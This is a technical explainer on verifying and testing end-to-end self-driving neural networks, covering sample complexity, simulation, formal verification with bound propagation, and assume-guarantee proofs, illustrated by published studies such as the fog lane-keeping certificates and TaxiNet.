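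Combining them is reasonable if successive versions behave alike, and developers can partly check this by running both on the same recordings. Suppose the new version plans a noticeably different path in one mile out of 10,000. Over 275 million miles, that comes to 27,500 miles, few enough to examine closely. However, the recordings contain only situations the fleet has already met, and a replay is an open-loop test, so it shows where the new version first departs from the old one but not where the car would end up.

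### Would training by parts need fewer examples?

Dividing the system and testing its parts may take fewer miles than testing the whole network. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) of Mobileye, a company that supplies driving systems to car makers, made this argument in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. They described cases where end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples than training the parts separately.

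They start from the same arithmetic as for test miles. A developer needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ examples to tell a system that fails with probability $\varepsilon$ from one that fails twice as often, because with far fewer examples neither system is likely to fail even once. They expect training to take several orders of magnitude more examples, though they don't prove it.

They then consider a system in which an accident requires several things to go wrong together. The car hits another vehicle only if the camera misses it, the radar misses it, and it is in a dangerous position. Call these events $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$. If each is nearly independent of the others, so that knowing about the others raises its probability by a factor of at most $c$, then

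$$P(\text{accident}) \;\le\; c^3\, P(z_1)\,P(z_2)\,P(z_3)$$

With a probability of one in a million for each event and $c = 1.1$, the result is about $1.3 \times 10^{-18}$. A developer can estimate each probability from millions of examples, whereas confirming the result directly would take around $10^{18}$. For $T$ events of probability $p$, testing each event separately takes on the order of $1/p$ examples and testing them together takes $(1/p)^T$, so the gap grows exponentially with $T$. The calculation for the whole car doubles the sum of the parts' failure probabilities and adds the chance that the car fails even though every part worked.

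The mathematics is sound, so the argument depends on whether its assumptions hold in traffic:

- **Near-independence.** Spray or a dirty windscreen can affect several sensors at once. Checking that $c$ is really 1.1 is also expensive, because two one-in-a-million failures coincide by chance only once in $10^{12}$ cases. Engineers can get round this by disabling the radar on purpose and testing the camera alone, but only in conditions they think of.
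- **Dangerous objects are no harder to detect.** Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua reason that a vehicle directly ahead is close and therefore easy to see. The pedestrian behind the van is a counterexample, since the van makes the person both harder to see and more likely to be hit.
- **Almost nothing goes wrong when every part works.** Their example of such a failure is a tyre that suddenly explodes. This assumption ignores the semantic gap, because each part can meet its specification while the specifications together leave something out. The school-bus fault may be a case of this, since the car detected the bus and stopped for it before following a different priority.

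The saving also comes more from redundancy than from having meaningful parts. Two end-to-end networks with separate sensors would have the same mathematical advantage if either could trigger the brakes and their failures were independent, while a modular system with a single camera and a single detector would not.

Later theoretical work shows a smaller gap in a related problem, where a model reaches its answer by applying one learned step $T$ times. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) shows that if the training data contain only final answers, the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to $T$. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) shows that if the data contain every intermediate step, the number need not grow with $T$. These results support supervising intermediate outputs, as multi-head networks do. However, neither paper concerns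 driving, and their models repeat the same step, whereas a driving system has different parts.

End-to-end learning can even be easier than learning the individual step. The 2025 paper constructs a case where the final answer is always the same, so learning it takes no examples, although learning the step takes many. In driving, a detector may need thousands of images to learn to tell a van from a lorry, even though the car should brake for both.

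Since 2016, developers have gone against the recommendation to train by parts but have kept the redundancy. Waymo, for example, merged its specialised models but still combines cameras with laser sensors and radar, partly because radar works in the heavy rain, fog or dust that can blind a camera. This physical difference is a better reason to expect the sensors to fail nearly independently than a count of past failures could be.

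### Can simulation supply the missing miles?

Waymo runs tens of billions of miles in closed-loop simulation. This can save a great deal of testing because developers can choose to run only the dangerous moments. Suppose a pedestrian steps out on one in 100,000 drives past a parked van, and the network hits the person in one of 500 such cases. On the road, there would be one collision in 50 million drives past a van. If someone steps out in every simulated run, 10,000 runs produce about 20 collisions. The developer then multiplies the two probabilities:

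$$P(\text{collision}) = P(\text{steps out}) \times P(\text{collision} \mid \text{steps out}) = \frac{1}{100{,}000} \times \frac{1}{500}$$

More elaborate versions make many dangerous events more frequent at once and weight each simulated collision by its real probability divided by its simulated probability. In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues trained simulated drivers to create such events and reported that this cut the test driving needed by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

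The estimated collision rate can be no more accurate than the probabilities that go into it. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as the developer assumed, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate. Simulated pedestrians must also look and move enough like real ones for the network to react in the same way. Running more simulated miles reduces neither error, so a developer cannot simply add simulated miles to the miles driven on roads.

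An accelerated search looks for failures rather than estimating how often they occur. Software varies factors such as the pedestrian's speed, the gap between parked vehicles or the angle of the sun, and keeps adjusting them in whichever direction brings the car closer to a collision. This finds faults efficiently before passengers encounter them. A collision found in a realistic scene is good evidence of a problem, but finding none is much weaker evidence of safety, because the search covers only the factors someone built into the simulator. To find the school-bus fault, a search would have needed to keep the bus stationary long enough for the car to treat it as an obstruction. Waymo reports that it validated its update before installing it but does not describe how, and most of the violations now under investigation happened afterwards.

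## How much of a driving network's behaviour can be proved?

A search that finds no collision covers only the situations it tried. Formal verification instead proves that a property holds for every input in a mathematically defined set, including inputs that nobody has tested. Most of this work concerns robustness, which means that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. If $x$ is a camera image and $f(x)$ the steering command, the network is robust around $x$ when

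$$\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad |f(x') - f(x)| \le \delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel, and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable change in steering. A robust network can still be unsafe. One that drives straight on whatever the camera shows always satisfies this condition, and one that fails to detect a pedestrian in both $x$ and $x'$ can satisfy it too.

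### What tests of robustness have found

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GWMDriveVLA*, tested VLAs with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on damaged camera images. Blur and dimming lowered published models' NAVSIM scores by up to 7.18 points on average. Scores on clean images did not predict which models would cope best with damage, and 17 of 55 pairs of models swapped rank in artificial snow. Training on blurred and darkened images cut one planner's average score drop under those conditions from 2.20 points to 0.38 without lowering its clean score. The training also helped with motion blur, but hardly at all with unrelated kinds of damage.

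These losses may understate the problem, because a planner can score well on NAVSIM without data on the current traffic. Fu and colleagues also warn that a small loss can mean the model ignores its camera input.

Closed-loop tests can show much larger effects. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) disturbed only the camera images of two end-to-end networks in the CARLA simulator. The driving score fell by up to 99%, and disturbing only some of the frames was enough to cause severe failures. They tested on a single 1.1 km route, so the results don't show how often such failures would occur.

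### How bound propagation works

Bound propagation starts with a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that the output cannot leave. Take a tiny network whose only input is the strength of the fog, $s$, between 0 and 1. It has two neurons, both rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 2s - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, 1 - s), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

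The output $y$ is the steering angle in degrees. As $s$ goes from 0 to 1, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each stay between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2.

The true range is only 0.5 to 1. The calculation lets both neurons reach their maximum at once, although $h_1$ is large only when $h_2$ is small. This kind of error is always safe, because it can make the calculated range too wide but never too narrow.

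Suppose the car stays in its lane as long as $y$ never exceeds 1.3. Knowing that $y$ lies between 0 and 2 doesn't prove that the car stays in its lane, but a verifier can cut the input range into equal pieces, bound $y$ on each one and combine the results.

| Pieces | Calculated range of $y$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 to 1.25 |
| True range | 0.5 to 1 |

The proof succeeds with four pieces and covers all of the infinitely many values of $s$. If the limit were 0.9, the claim would be false, so no number of pieces would prove it.

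CROWN, a widely used method, gets tighter results by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. In this example, $h_1$ is never more than $s$, and $h_2$ equals $1 - s$, so $y \le s + (1 - s) = 1$. CROWN finds the exact maximum without cutting the range.

### Why exact verification is slow

Each ReLU neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero. Once a verifier has determined which of the two each neuron does, the network reduces to a linear function, which is quick to check. But $n$ undetermined neurons allow up to $2^n$ combinations. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks exactly is NP-complete, so every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case.

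An annual competition measures the progress of neural network verifiers. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the best tools combine bound propagation with splitting and run on graphics processors. The winner proved or refuted 3,164 of the 3,373 properties in the main track. One of the test sets turns logic puzzles into small ReLU networks, so proving or refuting the property of the network also solves the puzzle. A fast exact verifier would therefore be a fast solver for a class of famously hard problems.

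Many of these properties are modest by the standards of driving. In one test set, the property to be proved is that a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. The camera moves that made World4Drive's path error rise sharply were about a metre.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes, which ordinary networks do correctly more than 95% of the time. One network trained for verification was right 83.5% of the time, and provably stayed right for 66.0% of images when every pixel could change by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. Another, trained for changes of up to 8/255, was right 57.2% of the time and provably stayed right for 35.5% of images. Even on networks trained this way, the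 winning tool failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 checks within 1,000 seconds each.

The reliability of a proof also depends on the program that produces it. The competition's fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one such answer. The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. An assessor would have good reason to ask for such proofs too.

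### Writing a requirement over pixels

Even a faster verifier would need a formal statement of the property to be proved. People understand "the car brakes when a child is about to cross", but nobody can write "a child is about to cross" as constraints on pixels. The constraints would have to include every child, posture, coat and kind of light, and exclude a child who is waiting for a bus.

The usual substitute is the set of all images within $\varepsilon$ of one recorded image. If the child stands half a metre further to the left, many pixels change by far more than any $\varepsilon$ that a verifier can handle. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) points out that an $\varepsilon$ large enough to include the same scene at night also includes images that no camera could produce.

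Another approach defines the requirement in terms of a second network's outputs. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) used the rule that a vehicle must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. One network detected the lights and cars in dashcam images, and another chose whether to brake. They then tried to prove that small changes to the image could not make the networks break the rule.

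| Largest change to a pixel | Images with a proof |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can record. A missing proof doesn't mean that the networks break the rule, since the bounds may be too loose. A more serious problem is that the rule doesn't require the car to brake if the detector misses a red light, so the two networks can satisfy the rule while the car drives through the light.

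VLAs also take text as input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token instruction can take about $10^{94}$ forms. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier without information about a model's inner workings may, in the worst case, have to try every possible input. The practical alternative is to restrict the inputs to a set with a known structure, such as a fixed grammar of commands.

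### Proving that a car keeps its lane in fog

Ghalan and colleagues chose a problem that avoids both obstacles as far as possible. Their networks are small and control only the steering, while a separate controller holds a simulated Tesla at 20 mph. The car drives on two roads in CARLA, a highway and an urban arterial road with tighter corners and its intersections excluded. For each road, they trained one network only on clear conditions and another on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The four networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units. Networks this small are hard to train well, so each one learned from a larger network that the researchers did not verify.

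To describe fog mathematically, they captured two images at each of a series of positions along the road, one clear and one in fog, with the camera in exactly the same place. They then blended the two:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{fog}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

At $s = 0$ the image is clear, and at $s = 1$ it shows the simulator's fog at full strength. Night and low sun work the same way. At each position, the verifier has to cover one unknown number instead of thousands of pixels. Ghalan and colleagues cut the range of $s$ into 16 pieces and applied CROWN to each.

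They also had to decide how much steering error is acceptable. The lane is 3.500 m wide and the car 2.164 m, so a centred car has $(3.500 - 2.164)/2 = 0.668$ m to spare on each side. At speed $v$, a constant steering error $\Delta\delta$ turns a car with wheelbase $L$ away from the lane at a rate of $v\,\Delta\delta/L$. After $t$ seconds the car's heading is wrong by $v\,\Delta\delta\,t/L$, so the car is moving sideways at $v^2\Delta\delta\,t/L$. Over $T$ seconds, this adds up to a sideways shift of

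$$y(T) = \frac{v^2 T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta$$

They set this shift to 0.668 m, with $v = 8.94$ m/s, $L = 3.005$ m and $T = 1.85$ s:

$$\Delta\delta = \frac{2 \times 3.005 \times 0.668}{8.94^2 \times 1.85^2} \approx 0.0147 \text{ radians} \approx 0.84^\circ$$

The networks express steering as a fraction of a 70-degree limit, so the tolerance is $0.84/70 = 0.0120$. The tolerance is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at 60 mph, with everything else the same, it would be less than a tenth of a degree.

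The time $T$ is how long a steering error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves its lane. Ghalan and colleagues fitted $T$ = 1.85 seconds to the highway laps and reused that value on the arterial. They called a network certified in a condition if no choice of strengths along the road could push its steering change, averaged over the whole lap, beyond the tolerance. They measured each change from the same network's steering on the clear image.

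They also drove each network for three laps in every condition. The table leaves out clear conditions, where the certificate is true by definition.

| Training and test condition | Highway laps | Highway proof | Arterial laps | Arterial proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only, in fog | Stayed in lane | Certified | Left lane | Not certified |
| Clear only, at night | Left lane | Not certified | Left lane | Not certified |
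| Clear only, in low sun | Left lane | Not certified | Left lane | Not certified |
| Mixed, in fog | Stayed in lane | Certified | Stayed in lane | Not certified |
| Mixed, at night | Stayed in lane | Certified | Stayed in lane | Not certified |
| Mixed, in low sun | Stayed in lane | Certified | Stayed in lane | Certified |

The proof and the laps agree in all six highway cases and four of the six arterial cases. The highway cases are weaker evidence than they look because the researchers chose $T$ to fit those laps, although the verdicts hold for a fairly wide range of values. The researchers did not adjust $T$ for the arterial.

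In the other two, the car drove well but the verifier did not issue a certificate. The proof covers more conditions than the laps do, because it lets the strength of the fog or darkness differ at each of 133 positions. Ghalan and colleagues found patterns of strengths that push the average to about 1.2 times the tolerance, so the missing certificates are not due to loose bounds. Real fog does come in patches, though rarely in the worst-case pattern. Testing every combination of just ten strengths at each position would take $10^{133}$ laps, while the proof takes a few minutes on one graphics processor.

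Even a successful certificate covers little of what driving involves. It applies to the recorded camera positions and to blends of the recorded images. The networks did not have to brake, give way or respond to a pedestrian.

### Does the proof explain the failures in fog?

Ghalan and colleagues base their main argument for verification on the arterial results of the network trained only on clear conditions. In full-strength fog, its average steering change was 0.69 times the tolerance, so a check at that strength alone would have passed it, but at $s = 0.41$ the change was 1.01 times the tolerance. In low sun, the change was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at $s = 0.60$. The car left its lane on every lap in both conditions, and the researchers conclude that the failure lay at strengths between the test cases.

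This conclusion doesn't follow. The failed laps took place at full strength, where the calculated change was within the tolerance, so a worse figure for a strength the car never encountered can't by itself explain why it left the lane. The laps show that the criterion missed two failures at full strength, and that the refusals were right for a reason the laps did not test.

The averaging may be partly responsible. The car takes 1.85 seconds to leave the lane, which spans only one or two of the 133 recorded positions because they are 1.6 seconds of driving apart. A steering error of ten times the tolerance at five positions in a row would raise the lap's average by only 0.38 times the tolerance. Errors to the left and right also cancel, even on different corners. Ghalan and colleagues tried judging each network by its worst frame, but this rejected networks that drive cleanly. An average over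 a few neighbouring positions would fit their derivation better than an average over the whole lap.

The tolerance also assumes that the car starts in the middle of its lane. In clear conditions, this network strayed by up to 0.42 m of the available 0.668 m. A steering error of 0.69 times the tolerance would use another 0.46 m, which is more than the 0.248 m left at the car's worst point. Once the car drifts, its camera also views the road from positions that the recorded images don't cover.

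The fog result is sensitive to the choice of $T$. If $T$ were 1.84 seconds instead of 1.85, the figure of 1.01 would fall within the tolerance. At 1.5 seconds, roughly the human reaction time that the researchers cite to support their choice, it would be 0.66. The low-sun result is less sensitive, since at 1.5 seconds its figure would drop from 1.87 to 1.23 and still be outside the tolerance.

Blended images also differ from real fog, which hides distant objects more than near ones. Suppose full-strength fog preserves 80% of the contrast at 10 metres, and so about 11% at 100 metres. Fog half as dense would preserve 89% and 33% at those distances. An equal blend of the clear and foggy images preserves 90% and 55%, so it shows the distant road much more clearly than the thinner fog would.

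This difference could affect the network's behaviour. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a mathematical model of fog that reproduced the simulator's images fairly well, but they abandoned it because the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the simulator's fog. The intermediate blends could distort the verifier's results in the same way. Laps in thinner simulated fog would test this, and the researchers plan to drive at the fog strengths where the proof predicts failure.

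### Verifying in a smaller learned space

Ghalan and colleagues chose their one number by hand. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, let a network learn what should vary. In their method, SEVIN, an encoder compresses each grey image of 80 by 64 pixels into eight numbers, and a decoder redraws the image from them. They attach the decoder to the steering network that they want to verify:

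$$\text{eight numbers} \rightarrow \text{decoder} \rightarrow \text{image} \rightarrow \text{steering network} \rightarrow \text{steering command}$$

The verifier then has to cover a region described by eight numbers instead of 5,120 pixels. To define the region for right turns, Parameshwaran and Wang encode images paired with steering to the right and draw a boundary around a sample of the encodings. The network must not steer left for any point in this region. Other requirements keep the steering within a narrower range, such as 0.1 to 0.4.

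One study proved all five of its requirements for two steering networks on a simulated single-lane track, each in less than a second. After adding images with altered brightness or motion blur, it proved 45 of 50 cases. Checking two of the requirements directly on pixels took about seven to eleven times as long, although those checks covered a different set of images.

The faster proof covers only images that the decoder can generate, not images from a camera. It carries over to camera images only if the steering network responds to a redrawn image almost as it does to the original. Parameshwaran and Wang assume this and aim for a difference of about 1%. They can measure the difference on images they have, but not on those the car will encounter later. If the training images contain few pedestrians, the decoder may leave a pedestrian out of the redrawn scene, and the proof would then not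 cover how the car responds to that pedestrian.

The region has a similar weakness. It is built from a finite sample within two standard deviations of the average, plus a small margin, so it leaves out the unusual images an assessor would worry about most.

The method also needs a trustworthy way to decide which images show a right turn. Parameshwaran and Wang describe grouping images by the simulator autopilot's recorded actions, but their formal definition groups them by the steering network's own output. Under that definition, if the network steered left at a right-hand bend, the image would go in the left-turn group, where steering left counts as correct.

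SEVIN therefore turns the problem of writing a specification into one of getting the right training data. To verify braking for a child who is about to cross, a developer would need a decoder that can generate all such scenes and a region that contains only those scenes.

### How do verified networks compare with current driving models?

The largest network in the 2026 competition, VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters and recognises objects in photographs.

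| Network | Size | What the verifier has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ghalan and colleagues' largest | 101,888 ReLU units | One blending strength at each position |
| Parameshwaran and Wang's ResNet18 | About 11 million parameters | Eight learned numbers |
| Competition's vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | Changes of up to 1/255 to every pixel |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million parameters | Changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 |

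NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, and the version for vehicles has about 2 billion. Even the vehicle version is about 14 times the size of VGGNet-16 and more than 26,000 times the size of the competition's largest vision transformer. The transformer is the closer comparison because VLAs are also built on transformers. The winning tool's developers proposed the competition's vision transformers as a test set and made them shallow and narrow because the operations inside a transformer are harder to bound than ReLUs.

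The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. If only a single pixel can change, most neurons in a large network stay in the same state, so the verifier has few combinations of states to consider. The same network is far harder to verify if the whole scene can vary.

Verification tools may improve quickly. The competition's runner-up, which settled 3,108 properties, was largely the work of an AI coding agent over two months. But faster tools would only make larger calculations feasible. Even if a verifier could handle a 34-billion-parameter VLA in a second, someone would still have to write a mathematical description of a child about to cross. Researchers made the calculation smaller for an Audi network by splitting the network and verifying only its later layers, but this method requires a guarantee of which values the earlier layers can pass on.

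## Why is it hard to prove the whole safe from guarantees about its parts?

Verifying only a network's later layers is sound if someone can guarantee what the earlier layers pass on. Assume-guarantee reasoning is the general method for combining such promises. Engineers prove that one part is safe as long as the rest of the system meets an assumption, then prove separately that the rest does meet it. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write the simplest rule as

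$$\frac{\langle A,\, M_1,\, P\rangle \qquad \langle \text{true},\, M_2,\, A\rangle}{\langle \text{true},\, M_1 \parallel M_2,\, P\rangle}$$

Here $M_1$ is one part, $M_2$ is the rest of the system, $P$ is the safety property and $A$ is the assumption. The first expression above the line means that $M_1$ ensures $P$ in any system that satisfies $A$. The second means that $M_2$ satisfies $A$ without further assumptions. If both are true, the combined system satisfies $P$.

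### A braking proof in three lines

Suppose a modular car drives at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle. It takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s², so it needs

$$15 \times 0.5 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 6} = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 \text{ m}$$

to stop. Let $d$ be the true distance to the vehicle and $r$ the distance that perception reports. Each part has a contract:

1. Perception reports the distance to within 2 metres, so $|r - d| \le 2$.
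2. The planner orders braking whenever $r \le 28.25$.
3. The car stops within 26.25 metres of that order.

When the true distance has shrunk to 26.25 metres, line 1 ensures that $r$ is at most 28.25. By line 2, the planner has ordered braking by then, and by line 3, the car stops in time. Engineers can support line 1 by comparing perception with measured distances, prove line 2 from the planner's code, and support line 3 by measuring the brakes on a track. If they replace the camera with another that meets line 1, lines 2 and 3 still hold.

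Writing the proof out also exposes hidden assumptions, such as the assumption here that perception reports continuously. If it reports ten times a second, the car moves 1.5 metres between reports, and the planner has to brake at a reported 29.75 metres instead. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collects 423 assumptions from 104 papers that give guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems. More than half of the labels assigned to these assumptions concerned the mathematical model, while only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. Researchers therefore seldom state assumptions like the one in line 1.

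Line 1 is also the hardest to prove, even in a modular car. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, sketch a similar proof for a car that must stop within three seconds of a light turning red. They suggest building the perception contract from small regions around known images, and proving that the network gives every image in a region the same label. They report proving this for 125 regions in an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and for 52 more they could prove only that the network avoids particular wrong labels. The networks in that system have five inputs, whereas a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million. Outside the proved regions, they would rely on a runtime guard that triggers a fail-safe action.

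### The same proof with latent features

Now suppose that perception passes latent features $h$ to the planner instead of a distance. Line 1 can no longer be written, because it limited the error in a reported distance, and $h$ is a list of numbers without units, for which "within 2 metres" has no meaning. Line 2 also fails, because it required the planner to brake at a certain value of $r$, which no longer exists. Line 3 still holds, because it concerns only the brakes.

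The proof needs a named quantity that perception is guaranteed to estimate correctly and that the planner is guaranteed to act on. Without one, the proof fails even if the features contain an excellent estimate of the distance and the car brakes perfectly.

### Working out what perception has to get right

When nobody knows what to require of a part, engineers can sometimes derive the requirement from the rest of the system. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this for an experimental system that steers an aeroplane along a taxiway. A 24-layer network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the centreline and the angle of its heading. A controller then steers left, right or straight on. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the centreline's direction.

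The researchers left the network out of their model and allowed its estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. They divided position and heading into three ranges each, modelled the controller and the plane as a finite set of states, and traced back from every unsafe state to the estimates that led there. Ruling out those estimates leaves the weakest assumption, which permits every sequence of estimates that keeps the plane safe and no others.

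The result is more lenient than requiring the network to be right. Suppose the plane is well to the right of the centreline and pointing right. The network may report this correctly, or it may make one mistake, reporting either that the plane is near the centreline or that it is pointing straight ahead, because the controller steers left in all three cases. But the network must not make both mistakes at once, because the controller would then go straight on and the plane would leave the taxiway. An engineer can read this requirement, question it and test a network against it. Even with 303 possible estimates instead of nine, the calculation took only 82 seconds.

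This derivation establishes the rule's first premise. The second premise is that the camera and network always meet the requirement. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider this infeasible to prove because the network is too complex and nobody can describe the camera and every change of light mathematically. They propose instead to monitor the requirement as the plane moves, aborting if the network's sequence of estimates is not permitted.

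They tested this in a probabilistic model, using error rates measured on 11,108 images. The monitored plane never broke either safety limit. However, the probability that the monitor would have to abort approached 1 as the run got longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The monitor receives only the estimates, not the plane's true position. It relies on the model's simplification that the plane starts on the centreline and moves predictably, so the steering commands alone determine where it is. A gust of wind or a slippery taxiway could invalidate the guarantee.

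The method helps much less with a monolithic driving network. The only parts outside the network are the controllers that follow its path and the physics of the car, and none of these deals with pedestrians, lanes or traffic lights. The weakest assumption about the network therefore covers nearly the whole driving task. Its path must always avoid other road users, stay on the road and comply with the signals, within the limits of the tyres and brakes. The first premise is then easy to prove, because a car that accurately follows safe paths is safe, but the second is about as hard to prove as the safety of the whole car.

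The assumption is also harder to monitor for a self-driving car. TaxiNet's outputs describe the plane's position, but a car's planned path contains no information about whether anyone is in the way. The monitor would need its own view of the road, which would make it an independent safety check. The calculation would also be larger. With nine possible estimates, the taxiing plane has only seven reachable combinations of position and heading. Three other cars, each with 1,000 combinations of position and speed, have a billion combinations between them.

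### Giving the features a meaning afterwards

Another option is to keep the latent features and train a detector to interpret them. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, using an Audi network that computes from camera images the next point a car should drive to and the direction it should face. They wanted to prove that the network never steers far left when the road bends right.

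They cut the network near its output and trained a small detector for "road bends right" on the features at the cut. They then used a verifier to check whether any feature values within set bounds could make the detector report a right bend while the remaining layers steered far left. The verifier didn't have to analyze pixels or the many layers before the cut.

The verifier still needed bounds on the feature values. Bounds that cover every conceivable image would include images without texture, which the verifier would return as counterexamples. Cheng and colleagues instead set the bounds from the values that occurred in their training data, which came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway in varied weather and lanes. The proof assumes that the features stay within those bounds, and a runtime monitor warns if they don't.

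Recording only the minimum and maximum of each feature was often not enough for a proof. Suppose two features both range from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1. Separate ranges would allow one to be 0 while the other is 1, a combination that never occurs but could make the proof fail. Cheng and colleagues therefore sometimes also recorded the differences between neighbouring features.

With these bounds, they proved that the network never steers far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never steers straight ahead on one, and they suspect that a limitation of the network itself is the reason. Steering straight ahead on a sharp bend also takes a car out of its lane, and it is a more plausible error than steering far left.

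The proof depends on the detector as well as the bounds. If the detector misses a bend, the proof does not cover that image. For example, if 20% of images show a right-hand bend and the detector misses 5% of those, the proof leaves out 1% of all images, and nothing indicates which ones. This is the problem with line 1 in a new form, because the detector gives the features a meaning but somebody still has to show that the meaning is correct.

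For some facts, the researchers could not build a useful detector. Their detector for vehicles in adjacent lanes, which used the late features, did little better than chance. Without that detector, the requirement "don't steer into an occupied lane", which is among the most important for a path, can't be stated at this cut. The researchers suggest that a network which compresses an image into a few outputs discards whatever those outputs don't need. An engineer could cut the network earlier, where the information may still be present, but the verifier would then have more layers to analyse.

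### Sound proofs with unreadable interfaces

The interface between parts doesn't need a meaning if the only aim is a faster calculation. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) introduces CoVeNN, a tool that cuts a network into pieces and runs an existing verifier on each. The verifier's bounds on each piece's outputs become the assumption about the next piece's inputs.

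The paper works through a small example with two numbers at the cut, $n_1$ and $n_2$:

1. A quick calculation puts $n_1$ between −5 and 5 and $n_2$ between −10 and 10. These ranges are too wide to prove the property.
2. The tool searches for the extreme values that the first piece really produces and finds −2 to 2 and −4 to 4. These are only samples, so they may be too narrow.
3. It tries ranges in between, −3 to 3 and −5 to 5. If the verifier can't confirm them, its calculation still yields ranges that it can confirm, −4 to 4 and −7 to 7.
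4. With those ranges as its assumption, the second piece satisfies the property, which completes the proof.

The verifier has confirmed every range that the tool finally uses, so cutting the network can make a proof fail but can't let the tool prove something false. Unlike the bounds for the Audi network, these ranges need no runtime monitor, because the verifier derives them from the full set of permitted inputs.

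The researchers tested CoVeNN on seven networks and 140 properties. It proved 95 of the properties, while two leading verifiers proved 14 and 11 on their own. Both verifiers ran out of memory or time on most of the networks. Cutting the network into parts and refining the ranges both contributed to the gain, since a version without refinement proved 45. The deepest network had 110 layers but only about 706,000 parameters. All the properties concerned small changes to an image, and none of the networks was a driving model.

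CoVeNN therefore eases the memory problem but does not make requirements easier to write. An engineer can judge whether an error of 2 metres is acceptable at 15 m/s, but nobody can judge whether $n_2$ should stay between −7 and 7. A supplier could not use that range to build a replacement for the first piece, and a reviewer could not tell that it leaves out children. Retraining changes what the numbers represent, so engineers would have to recompute the ranges. The ranges are useful intermediate steps in a proof about the whole network, but that proof still starts from a set of pixels.

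### Why a contract on one head doesn't bind the planner

A multi-head network appears to restore the braking proof, because its object head outputs a distance $g(h)$ in metres. The network computes both this distance and the path $f(h)$ from the shared features $h$. Engineers can state the bound $|g(h) - d| \le 2$ and test it as they would in a modular car.

The problem is now in line 2. The modular planner received the reported distance, and its contract guaranteed that it would act on it. The planning head receives $h$ instead, so line 2 would have to state that $f(h)$ brakes whenever $g(h) \le 28.25$. Nothing in the design ensures this, and the outputs of the two heads can be inconsistent. Even a planner that receives the object list may not depend on it. In the CARLA ablation described earlier, removing the list hardly affected the driving, so a contract on the list would have done little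 to constrain the path.

Engineers could try to prove the new line 2 with a verifier, as Cheng and colleagues did for steering, but they would need sound bounds on $h$ and a network small enough to analyse.

Joint training adds a second difficulty. Kapse gives the usual form of the training error as

$$L = L_{\text{perception}} + \beta\, L_{\text{planning}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how much planning counts. Both terms adjust the shared features. If developers change $\beta$, or add recordings to improve the planning, the object head changes too, and its 2-metre guarantee needs new evidence.

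The heads' errors also become linked. Suppose the object head misses a pedestrian once in 1,000 cases and the planner fails to respond once in 1,000. If these failures were independent, both would happen together once in a million cases, but they could happen together once in 1,000 if both come from shared features that omit the pedestrian. An engineer who treated the object head as an independent check on the planned path would then underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of up to 1,000.

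*Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) gives experimental evidence that perception training changes the planner. Adding perception heads to a planner called TransFuser raised its driving score from 82.6 to 83.6. When the researchers also trained it to match the features of various large vision models, its score with the heads stayed between 88.8 and 89.3 whichever model it matched. Without the heads, the choice of model mattered more. But this influence acts during training, and it doesn't guarantee that the planner will act consistently with a particular perception output on the road.

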